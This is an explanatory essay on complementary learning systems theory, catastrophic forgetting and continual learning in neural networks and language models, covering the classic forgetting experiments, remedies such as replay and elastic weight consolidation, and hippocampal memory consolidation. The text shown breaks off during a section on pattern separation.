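# Complementary learning systems, catastrophic forgetting and the case that general AI needs continual learning

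## How brains and language models store what they learn

According to complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, the brain can keep learning without losing what it already knows because it has two stores. The hippocampus quickly stores particular events, and the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge by learning from the hippocampus over time. A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude stores its knowledge in a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer normally stops changing before releasing the model. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers conclude that such a model cannot keep learning, and therefore cannot become generally intelligent.

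### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network. It takes in numbers that represent a piece of text, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has many billions of them. Nobody writes a fact into a particular weight. A model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France shows only in its output, when it gives "Paris" a high probability after the words "The capital of France is". The same weights also contribute to a vast number of other predictions.

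Developers set the weights by gradient descent. In each step a program runs the network on some example text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and works out the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The program then calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. Finally it moves each weight a small distance in whichever direction lowers the loss. As a formula:

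$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (one for each weight) and η for the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. If the learning rate is 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 becomes 0.48 after one step.

Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so a model usually learns little from seeing a sentence once and needs many examples of most things before it predicts them well. The loss also covers only the examples in the current step and includes nothing to preserve what the network learned from earlier ones. Training on new material alone can therefore erase old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

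Pretraining consists of a very large number of these steps over a huge body of text, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on new and usually much smaller sets of data, such as examples of good answers. In deployment, the developer releases the model for people to use. Producing an answer uses the weights but does not change them, so the model stays the same however many people use it.

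Developers do release new versions of their models. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a researcher's overview from 2026, describes models being retrained roughly once a year and adjusted every few weeks in between, and compares this to software updates. It also reports that no company yet changes a model's weights continuously and at scale based on what users tell it.

### What happens to a fact told to a chatbot

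People can still give a deployed model new information by putting it in the context window, the text that the model can attend to at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, describes the window as a "working memory", distinct from the data the model was trained on. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* gives a maximum of a million tokens for the company's flagship models, enough for about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

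Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister Ana is coming to dinner and is allergic to peanuts. The application places her message in the context window, and the model computes a reply from the window's contents and its weights. No training step takes place, so the allergy is not stored in the weights. When she asks for a dessert recipe ten messages later, the chatbot suggests one without peanuts because the application has sent the whole conversation through the model again, including the sentence about Ana.

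If the conversation is long enough, the window fills up. According to Anthropic, some chat applications then drop the oldest text first. The woman's mention of the allergy can therefore be lost during the conversation. Otherwise it stays in the window until the session ends. When she opens a new chat the following week, the window is empty and the weights are the same as before she mentioned her sister, so the model has no record of what Ana can't eat.

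Many chat applications now work around this by saving short notes about their users, or searching old conversations, and copying the relevant lines into the new window. The application must supply Ana's allergy as text each time, because the allergy isn't stored in the model's weights as the capital of France is.

### Episodic, semantic and implicit memory

A friend who heard about the allergy once would probably remember it, and might also remember where the conversation took place. Episodic memory is the memory of particular events, with their time and place. Semantic memory is general knowledge detached from the occasion of learning it. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France, for example, but don't remember when they learned it. Psychologists call both kinds explicit or declarative memory, because people can bring their contents to mind and state them. People demonstrate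 implicit memory by doing things instead. Someone who can ride a bicycle has learned a lot about balance and steering but could not write most of it down.

The kinds of memory differ in how quickly and where in the brain they form. Park (2026) reviews the evidence in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI needs a counterpart to the hippocampus. The hippocampus and the regions around it can record an event after one exposure, using a small set of active neurons. Skills and habits depend more on other structures, including the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, and build up over many repetitions as outcomes turn out better or worse than expected. Injury can also impair one kind of memory and spare others, as in the studies Park cites of patients with hippocampal damage who had poor memory for events but intact general knowledge and language.

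Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of memory a language model has. Writers who apply CLS theory to AI tend to liken the weights to the neocortex and its semantic memory, since a model can state a huge number of facts without any record of where it learned them. Park instead compares the weights to implicit memory, because training is gradual, works by correcting errors and spreads each lesson over many weights, much as a habit forms. Both comparisons fit some of the facts, and a model's weights need not match any one part of the brain. But on either view, the model by itself has no episodic memory of its use, such as a record that a certain woman mentioned her sister last Tuesday.

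*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, describes the memory systems built around language models as having "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". This appears to reverse Park's view mostly because the two discuss different systems. Park is writing about the network by itself, which keeps no record of events. The 2026 paper is about the network together with its saved notes and transcripts, which record events quite well but have no route into the weights. In the terms of CLS theory, this combined system lacks consolidation, the gradual transfer of new memories into a lasting, general store.

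### What continual learning requires

In continual learning, a system makes lasting improvements from new experience throughout its life without losing what it already knows. Its earlier and later learning should also help each other, which researchers call positive transfer. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts. She will pick up the next one faster, and it may improve her grasp of the earlier ones.

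Continual learning requires improvements to last. In-context learning doesn't meet this requirement, because a model can pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its context window but loses the improvement when the window closes. Continual learning also requires the model to keep what it learned before, unlike transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a model to a new task and accept that it may get worse at the old one. A system that trains on all its tasks at once, with all the data available, avoids the problem of preserving old learning, but in life tasks and data usually arrive over time.

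Researchers have ways to put numbers on this. Berkeley researchers and their colleagues, in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), trained a model on K tasks in a fixed order and tested it on every task after each stage. Write a(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after it has trained on the first i tasks, with i = 0 for the model before any of this training. Backward transfer, B, and forward transfer, F, are then two averages:

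$$B = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left[a(K,j) - a(j,j)\right]}{K-1}$$

$$F = \frac{\sum_{j=2}^{K} \left[a(j-1,j) - a(0,j)\right]}{K-1}$$

Backward transfer compares how well the model does on each old task at the very end with how well it did just after learning it. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the model's accuracy on a task it has not yet trained on with its accuracy before any training at all. Imagine a model that learns French and then Spanish. It scores 80% in French after the French lessons but only 60% after the Spanish ones, so backward transfer is −20 points. Its Spanish score, meanwhile, rose from 20% to 35% during the French lessons, before it had seen any Spanish exercises, so forward transfer is +15 points. This model has passed one test and failed another. (The forward measure is also a little narrow. It captures a head start, but would miss a learner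 who begins a new subject at zero and then races through it.)

Real methods are also uneven in how well they learn new things and keep old ones. A frozen model, the simplest case, keeps everything and learns nothing. The Berkeley group tried eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion weights. One of them, GEPA, leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the instructions given before each question, keeping the versions that work best. On a sequence of three unrelated tasks, it raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Forgetting can therefore happen in written instructions as well as in weights, if a program keeps overwriting the instructions to suit the latest task.

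Another method, SDFT, trains the weights on new material while pulling the model's answers towards those of its previous version. It was the only one of the eight to finish that sequence with all three scores at or above their starting values. But when the researchers used it to teach the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two methods that compress the text in hand or temporarily adapt to it preserved the unchanged facts best, but they hardly learned the new ones.

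These results come from one small model, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* acknowledges that larger models may behave differently. The results still show that continual learning is not a single ability that a model either has or lacks. Much of the research has concentrated on the second demand. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have paid far more attention to whether a model forgets past tasks than to whether those tasks can help it learn future ones.

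None of the three demands requires the learning to take place in the weights. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers took for granted that learning happens in the weights, before deployment and by gradient descent. They argue that a system can also accumulate ability in saved notes and reusable skills. If they are right, frozen weights alone do not rule out continual learning, and evaluations should judge the model together with the software around it.

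### Two meanings of general AI

The other loose term in the argument is "generally intelligent". One meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human cognitive abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten areas, following a standard theory behind human intelligence tests, and give each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero in long-term memory storage, where the sample questions include recalling the name of a person met yesterday.

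If AGI means this, the argument from continual learning is very strong, partly because the definition includes the ability to store new information. A system that lacks this ability cannot score above 90%, however good it is at everything else. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) is stricter. It treats general intelligence as sufficiency in every area, so skill in mathematics cannot make up for an inability to remember. But a definition can establish only that a general AI must remember, not that it needs two stores like the brain's. It is also debatable whether a model with well-kept notes passes, though Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide the missing ability.

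In the other sense, general AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from their own definition, and use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered a purely financial definition, under which general AI is AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

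The argument that general AI needs continual learning has to rest on evidence about work. Some jobs, such as reviewing a contract or proving a theorem, come with all the information needed to do them. A model with frozen weights may do these very well if its training covered the right skills. Other jobs depend on months of familiarity with particular clients, colleagues and past mistakes, and a worker who started afresh every morning would be at the greatest disadvantage in these. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats the ability as important but "not obviously a necessary feature" for reaching any particular goal with AI. For example, a language model may find a proof that a mathematician doesn't, even if the mathematician learns new fields more efficiently.

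## Why training a network on new material erases the old

Catastrophic forgetting can happen in a network with only two weights, which is small enough to work through by hand. The network takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose task A is to output 1 when the input is (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Task B is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0). The network currently gives 0.5 for that input, so it needs more training. With a standard loss (half the squared error), each step changes a weight by

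$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(y - t)\,x_i$$

where t is the correct output and η is the learning rate. Task B's second input is 0, so the second weight never changes. Training lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0 and ends at (0, 0.5). The network now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 0.5 instead of 1. It has lost half of its old answer, although nobody trained it to answer task A differently.

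Any two weights that add up to 1 solve task A, and any pair whose first weight is 0 solves task B, so the network could do both tasks with the weights (0, 1). Training on task B alone doesn't reach them. It stops at (0, 0.5), because B's loss is already zero there.

Alternating between the tasks brings the weights closer to a solution for both. Training on task A again from (0, 0.5) splits the missing 0.5 equally between the weights, giving (0.25, 0.75). Training on task B then returns the first weight to 0, giving (0, 0.75), and the error on task A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The next cycle ends at (0, 0.875), and each further cycle halves the error again. Mixing old and new examples in this way is called interleaved learning.

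The other way to prevent forgetting is to separate the codes. If task A used the input (0, 1) and task B used (1, 0), each would depend on its own weight, and training on one could not affect the other. In general, one training step on task B changes the output on task A by

$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\,(y_B - t_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

The last term is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two inputs and adds the results. It equals 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Separate codes, whose dot product is 0, prevent interference, but then nothing the network learned about task A would give it a head start on task B.

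### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found a much more severe version of this problem in a network that learned arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) describe its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units between input and output, and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a problem had its own 12 input units, and the other four represented the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so consecutive digits shared two. The codes for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 therefore shared six of their seven active units, although the answers were different.

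The network learned addition without trouble when all the problems came in random order. McCloskey and Cohen then tried teaching it in stages, which they thought was closer to how children learn. They trained it on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it made no mistakes, and then on the 17 "twos" facts. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the score fell to 20% within five passes and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth pass, the network could not answer any of the ones problems. At first, it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets.

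People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then learned a different adjective for each syllable. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra inputs to show which list to answer from. People still remembered about half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that made the network forget almost all of it. Changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate or the amount of practice on the first list did not solve the problem.

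Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether networks could recognise items they had studied. His networks learned to reproduce each input as their output, so a close copy indicated that the item was familiar. He presented the items one after another, as in experiments with people, and the networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones, with a significant loss after just one trial. The networks retained items studied in groups better than items studied singly, but the losses were still large.

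Unlike people, the networks also did not get steadily better with practice at telling studied items from new ones, and they sometimes got worse. One explanation, which French's review takes from later work by Sharkey and Sharkey, is that a network trained to copy enough patterns eventually learns to copy anything, so every item looks familiar. Ratcliff tried several changes, including giving a network some prior knowledge and adding information about context, but none solved the two problems.

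### How much the order of training matters

Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected that the arithmetic result depended largely on the teaching schedule. They rebuilt the network and saw the same collapse, from 16 of 16 correct on the ones to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. But when they retrained it on a mixture of ones and threes, it relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were new to it. Three passes raised its score on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%. The weights had kept much of the information about the ones even while the network was getting nearly all of them wrong.

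Next they tried a schedule closer to a real arithmetic book, which mixes some old exercises with the new for practice. Over five stages they phased in the twos, threes, fours and fives while phasing out the earlier problems. The network then trained for 35 passes, or 2,730 trials, without any of the ones problems, and still got 91% of them right.

This is good evidence that strict blocks of training make forgetting look worse than it needs to be. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary network can learn continually, because the trainer had to keep the old problems and bring them back at the right times. French's review describes later experiments in which the old learning did not come back so easily. More recently, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, several studies have again found much of the old learning intact. Interference was strongest in the last layers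 of a network, while the earlier layers kept information about old tasks. Retraining the last layers was enough to recover much of the lost performance.

Animals may sometimes forget in the same way. French's review describes rats that learned to press a lever for food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. Rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, so if the 8-second training did erase the earlier learning, having both does not prevent every kind of catastrophic forgetting.

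### The stability-plasticity dilemma

A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it already has. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. A lookup table is perfectly stable because it stores each item in its own row, and adding a row does not change the others. However, it has no answer for an item it does not contain. A neural network can often answer questions it was not trained on because it uses many of the same weights for similar inputs, but training on new material changes those shared weights and can damage its old answers.

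French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that overlap between a network's codes for different inputs directly causes the forgetting. In his account, overlap matters most in the hidden units, where the network forms its own code for each input. He measured the overlap between two codes by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging the results. For example, the codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. The codes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero, so they do not interfere with each other.

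French tested the idea by changing the training so that it slightly strengthened the most active hidden units for each input and weakened the rest. Each input then had a sparser code, with only a few units strongly active. He trained a small network with eight hidden units on eleven associations and then a new one, and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the originals. An ordinary network needed 330 on average. Strengthening one unit per input cut this to 81, and strengthening two cut it to 53. With three it rose to 175, and with four the benefit almost disappeared, because the codes overlapped again.

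French expected these sparser codes to reduce the network's ability to generalise, since fewer units contribute to each answer. In a later review, he reported that other researchers had found poorer generalisation with sparse codes.

The learning rate creates a similar conflict. *The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies of Learning* (O'Reilly and McClelland, 2000) illustrates it with a single weight that rises when an input is active and falls when it is not. The input is active 70% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.005, the weight gradually settles near 0.7, the input's overall frequency. With a learning rate of 1, it jumps to match whatever happened last and keeps no trace of anything earlier. A slow rate is therefore better for learning what is generally true, but it would hardly register an event that happens only once.

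O'Reilly and McClelland conclude that remembering events requires fast learning and separate codes, while learning general patterns requires slow learning and overlapping codes. A single network can compromise between these requirements, but according to CLS theory, the brain does better by having a system for each task.

### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy is to store some old examples and mix them with the new ones. In the two-weight network, this means keeping task A's example and continuing to train on it during task B. Researchers tried many ways of choosing which old items to replay, and French's review reports that all of them reduced forgetting. Replaying stored examples has since been very influential in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

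Replay requires extra storage and training time. A network that trains on one old example for every new one does twice the work, and the store keeps growing if it must cover everything the network has learned. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that stored replay came to seem impractical as tasks became more numerous and complex, which led researchers to look for other methods. A trainer may also no longer have the old data. And if the store holds only a sample, replay does not protect skills that the sample misses.

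In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way to use replay without storing the old examples. Before training a network on new material, he fed it random inputs and recorded its outputs. He called each pair of input and output a "pseudopattern". He then mixed the pseudopatterns with the new examples, so that the network was trained to reproduce its old outputs while it learned the new material. This reduced forgetting substantially, though not as much as replaying the original examples.

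Pseudopatterns are less effective partly because they also preserve outputs that the old task never required, as the two-weight network shows. After learning task A, the network's weights are (0.5, 0.5), so a random input of (0, 1) gives an output of 0.5. Task A doesn't require that output, but training on the pseudopattern would hold the second weight at 0.5, when the network needs to raise it to 1 to solve both tasks.

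Later researchers used generative models, which produce realistic examples instead of random ones. The replay is then closer to the original data, but its quality depends on the generator. If the generator leaves out a rare kind of example, the network gets no practice on it. The generator is also a neural network that has to keep learning as new material arrives, so it can forget too.

### Separate modules

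Another approach is to store new learning in a different part of the system. In the network CALM, an unfamiliar input sets off a search for units that do not yet represent anything. In another, ALCOVE, each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to its own position, so an input unlike any earlier one uses mostly different weights. Both networks forget less because new learning overlaps less with old. The range of inputs each ALCOVE unit responds to is adjustable, and French's review notes that widening it brought back both the sharing between inputs and some of the interference.

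In the extreme case, an engineer gives every task its own module and freezes it after training. Later training then can't overwrite what the system learned for old tasks, but the system grows with each new task, and learning in one module doesn't improve another. The system must also select a module for each input. This is easy if someone labels the tasks, but much harder in an ordinary conversation that moves from tax law to a holiday in Spain.

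In 1997, French and, independently, Ans and Rousset built systems with a less strict separation, using one network for new information and another for long-term storage. The two networks passed pseudopatterns back and forth, so the long-term network practiced old material while learning the new. Both systems forgot gradually, much as people do. They drew on CLS theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*.

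These systems showed that a division like the brain's can work in a machine, but not that a machine needs one. French's review called it "far from obvious" that two interacting areas were the only solution. There was evidence for an alternative by 1993. McRae and Hetherington found that if they pretrained a single network on random samples from a highly structured domain, it could then learn new examples from that domain without catastrophic interference. The new examples resembled the old ones closely enough to fit the network's existing weights.

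### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to protect old learning inside a single network, without storing examples. Their method, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), takes its inspiration from evidence that the brain makes some connections between neurons harder to change after learning. When the network moves from task A to task B, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

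$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The first term, L_B, is the ordinary loss on task B. In the second, θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on task A. Squaring the difference makes the penalty grow faster the further the weight moves. Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was to task A from how sensitive the network's predictions on that task are to small changes in the weight, a quantity called Fisher information. The coefficient λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

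*EWGN* (2025) compares the effect to attaching a spring to every weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to task A. The method relies on large networks having many sets of weights that do a task equally well, so there is a good chance that one of the solutions to task B lies close to the old solution to task A.

The two-weight network has much less room, and EWC finds only a compromise. Both weights were equally important to task A, so both have F = 1. With λ = 1, training on task B ends at (0.25, 0.5), where the network outputs 0.75 instead of 1 on task A and 0.25 instead of 0 on task B. A larger λ reduces the error on task A but increases it on task B. No value of λ leads to (0, 1), because the penalty keeps the second weight at its old value of 0.5.

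EWC fails here because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Task A needs the two weights to add up to 1, so the second could safely rise as the first fell, but the formula has no term for changes that cancel out. Training with a penalty that also covered pairs of weights would reach (0, 1). But for a network with a billion weights, that penalty would need about half a billion billion numbers, mostly one for each pair.

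Full-sized networks have more freedom, and EWC helps them. In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of tasks made from images of handwritten digits. In one sequence each task shuffled the pixels, and in another it rotated the images. Networks trained with EWC forgot significantly less than those trained the ordinary way, but they learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. These tasks are convenient for research but quite artificial, because the network always has to name the same ten digits and each task begins and ends at a definite point.

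EWC needs a clear point where one task ends and the next begins, because that is when the program records the old weights and their importance. Daily experience has no such divisions. EWC also has to store at least two extra numbers for every weight, and each new task constrains more of the weights, so a network that has learned a great deal may have little freedom left to change. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, described EWC as promising but its wider usefulness and theoretical basis as unresolved.

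### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new tasks even when their weights are free to change. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Earlier training makes later learning worse, the opposite of positive transfer.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and again in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of tasks, each of which required a network to tell two kinds of image apart. They measured how well the network learned the current task, so forgetting earlier ones did not lower its score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs like the two-weight example. The later tasks were no harder on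 average, but the network had become worse at learning them.

One reason this can happen is that some hidden units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training makes this input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and gradient descent no longer changes its weights. The network then has fewer units that can learn. Other proposed explanations, cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), are based on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

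*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity, even with many layers. But they can represent only linear relationships, however many layers they have, so replacing ordinary networks with them would give up most of what makes deep learning useful.

Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It trains the network by gradient descent as usual, but also keeps a running estimate of how much each hidden unit contributes to the output, and occasionally resets a few of the least useful units to random starting weights. A new unit has no influence on the output at first, so the reset hardly disturbs what the network already does. The unit is then protected from further resets for a while so that it has time to become useful. This method kept the network learning well through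 the whole sequence of ImageNet tasks, but it does not solve catastrophic forgetting, because gradient descent can still overwrite the weights of the remaining units.

Later work has made loss of plasticity in deep learning look less inevitable. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that layer normalisation and weight decay can reduce it substantially. Layer normalisation rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range, which makes it harder for units to drift to extremes. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so they do not keep growing over a long training run. Engineers already used both techniques for other reasons, and neither requires replacing the network's units.

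The same essay mentions an argument that the experiments exaggerate the problem by switching abruptly from one task to the next. If the material changes gradually, a network may keep its plasticity. Whether gradual or abrupt change is more realistic depends on the setting. An accountant's work changes slowly for most of the year, but a new tax law or a new employer can change much of it suddenly.

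## How the hippocampus and neocortex share the work of learning

People can learn for decades without the sudden losses that McCloskey and Cohen found in their arithmetic network. Much of the evidence about how the brain does this comes from patients who have lost this ability. In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of a young man's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. The patient, known to researchers as H.M., was as intelligent as before and appeared to remember his more distant past. But he could remember almost nothing that happened after the operation, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before it.

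Other people with damage to this part of the brain have similar problems. McClelland and colleagues reported in a 1995 review that these patients struggle to learn new facts or arbitrary pairs of words, such as *locomotive* and *dishtowel*. They can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen only in a mirror. After studying a set of similar items, they can judge whether a new item belongs with them as well as people without the damage can. They can even learn new facts with enough repetition. The rest of the brain can therefore still learn, as long as it learns gradually.

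Hippocampal damage most impairs memories from shortly before the injury, while very old ones seem to survive. The gradient in between can stretch over 15 years or more in severe cases. A difference in how fast memories fade could explain at most part of this pattern. Suppose the brain makes two copies of each memory at the start, one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and one elsewhere that fades slowly. Losing the hippocampus would then make less difference to older memories, because their hippocampal copies would already have faded. But patients should still remember recent events at least as well as older ones, since the slow copies of recent events have had less time to fade.

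Experiments on animals have found the opposite. In 1992 Kim and Fanselow put rats in an unfamiliar chamber and gave them 15 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. They damaged the hippocampus of different rats 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. A week after surgery they put the rats back in the chamber, without the tone or the shocks, and measured how much of the time they froze in fear. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber, and the longer the researchers had waited, the more the rats froze. Something must have happened to the memory during those weeks that made it less dependent on the hippocampus. (The damage did not reduce the rats' fear of the tone itself, so learning that a single sound means danger seems not to need the hippocampus.)

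The evidence from people is harder to interpret. Researchers have tested depressed patients' memory for television programmes from different years, before and after electroconvulsive treatment, which disrupts the hippocampus. But the treatment may also affect other parts of the brain, and depression may have stopped the patients from taking in the more recent programmes properly.

### How a memory reaches the neocortex

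McClelland and colleagues explained the change by proposing that the hippocampus trains the neocortex. They used the example of someone, say a young girl, who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during her grandfather's 70th birthday party. The pictures, the words and the relatives around her produce a pattern of activity across many areas of her neocortex. This activity slightly changes the connections between the active neurons, but not enough for her to recall the evening later.

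At the same time, the pattern passes into the hippocampus in a compressed form that uses far fewer neurons. McNaughton, one of the three authors, had called this a "summary sketch". The connections between these neurons immediately change a lot, so activity in some of them can later reactivate the rest. When somebody mentions the party, part of the original pattern returns in the girl's neocortex and passes to her hippocampus. The hippocampus fills in what is missing, and its return connections recreate the whole pattern in the neocortex. McClelland and colleagues call this reinstatement, and proposed that it also happens without a reminder, during rest and sleep.

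Each reinstatement changes the neocortical connections a little more, until the neocortex can produce the pattern without help. As a simple illustration, suppose every reinstatement closes a fixed fraction c of the gap between what the neocortex can recall alone and full recall. After n reinstatements, the strength of the neocortical memory is then

$$s_n = 1 - (1 - c)^n$$

If c is 0.1, the neocortical memory has 10% of its full strength after one reinstatement, 52% after seven and 95% after 28. A person would therefore keep very little of the memory if they lost their hippocampus after the first reinstatement, but nearly all of it if the loss came after the 28th.

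McClelland and colleagues produced a curve of this shape with a small neural network that represented a rat's neocortex. They trained it on 20 random associations, which stood for the rat's other experiences, and then added one for the shocks in the chamber. The network practised all 21 once per simulated day. Its progress on the new association matched the fear of Kim and Fanselow's rats to within the margin of error. This match is only modest support for the theory, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate to fit the rats' results. They also simulated only the training examples the hippocampus would supply, not the hippocampus itself, and nobody knew how often real reinstatements took place.

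The same process can turn an episodic memory into a semantic one. The girl will come across Armstrong's words again in documentaries and at school, but usually without any reminder of the party. The neocortex accumulates what the reinstatements have in common, while the hippocampal record of everything else fades. She may end up knowing what Armstrong said without remembering where she heard it. She may also keep her memory of the party if her family retells the story every year.

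### Why the neocortex learns slowly

McClelland and colleagues taught a neural network about penguins to show what could go wrong if the brain stored events in the neocortex straight away. The network, designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart, first learned facts about eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", it produced every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Between the input and output were eight units in which the network formed its own code for each item.

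At first these codes were meaningless. After 25 passes through the facts, the code for an oak was closer to the code for a canary than to the code for a pine. By 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had grouped the trees, flowers, birds and fish correctly. These groups helped it generalise. When the researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing it was, the sparrow's code became similar to those of the robin and the canary. The network could then infer what else sparrows have and do.

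The researchers next taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, they mixed these facts in with everything the network had learned before. The learning rate was the same in both cases.

With focused learning, the network learned the penguin facts much faster, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim and don't fly, but its answers about the robin and the canary became much worse. With interleaved learning, the network needed many more presentations of the penguin facts, but it eventually learned them with hardly any damage to its other knowledge.

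The old and new examples share weights, as in the two-weight network, and interleaving them leads to weights that suit both. The network gradually forms a separate code for the penguin. In the brain, the hippocampus can remember the penguin in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that focused practice can also harm a real brain. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich reported in a personal communication that when monkeys and people repeat the same movement too often, neurons in the part of the cortex that senses the limb can lose their distinct responses, and the limb can lose coordination. Therapy that mixes different exercises can correct this.

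Interleaving also requires old examples, and the theory was less clear about where the brain gets them. In the simulation, the researchers supplied the examples of robins and canaries. A person might see real robins or think about them, but few people review everything they know about birds after learning about a new one. McClelland and colleagues suggested that replaying a new memory during one stage of sleep might prime related knowledge in the neocortex, which would then become active during a later stage. They had no data on how much the hippocampus contributes to this practice of old material.

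### Separation and completion in the hippocampus

To learn quickly without erasing earlier memories, the hippocampus gives different events codes that hardly overlap. Signals from across the neocortex converge on the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and pass from there to the dentate gyrus. The dentate gyrus gives similar experiences distinct codes, a process called pattern separation. It relies on sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active at a time.

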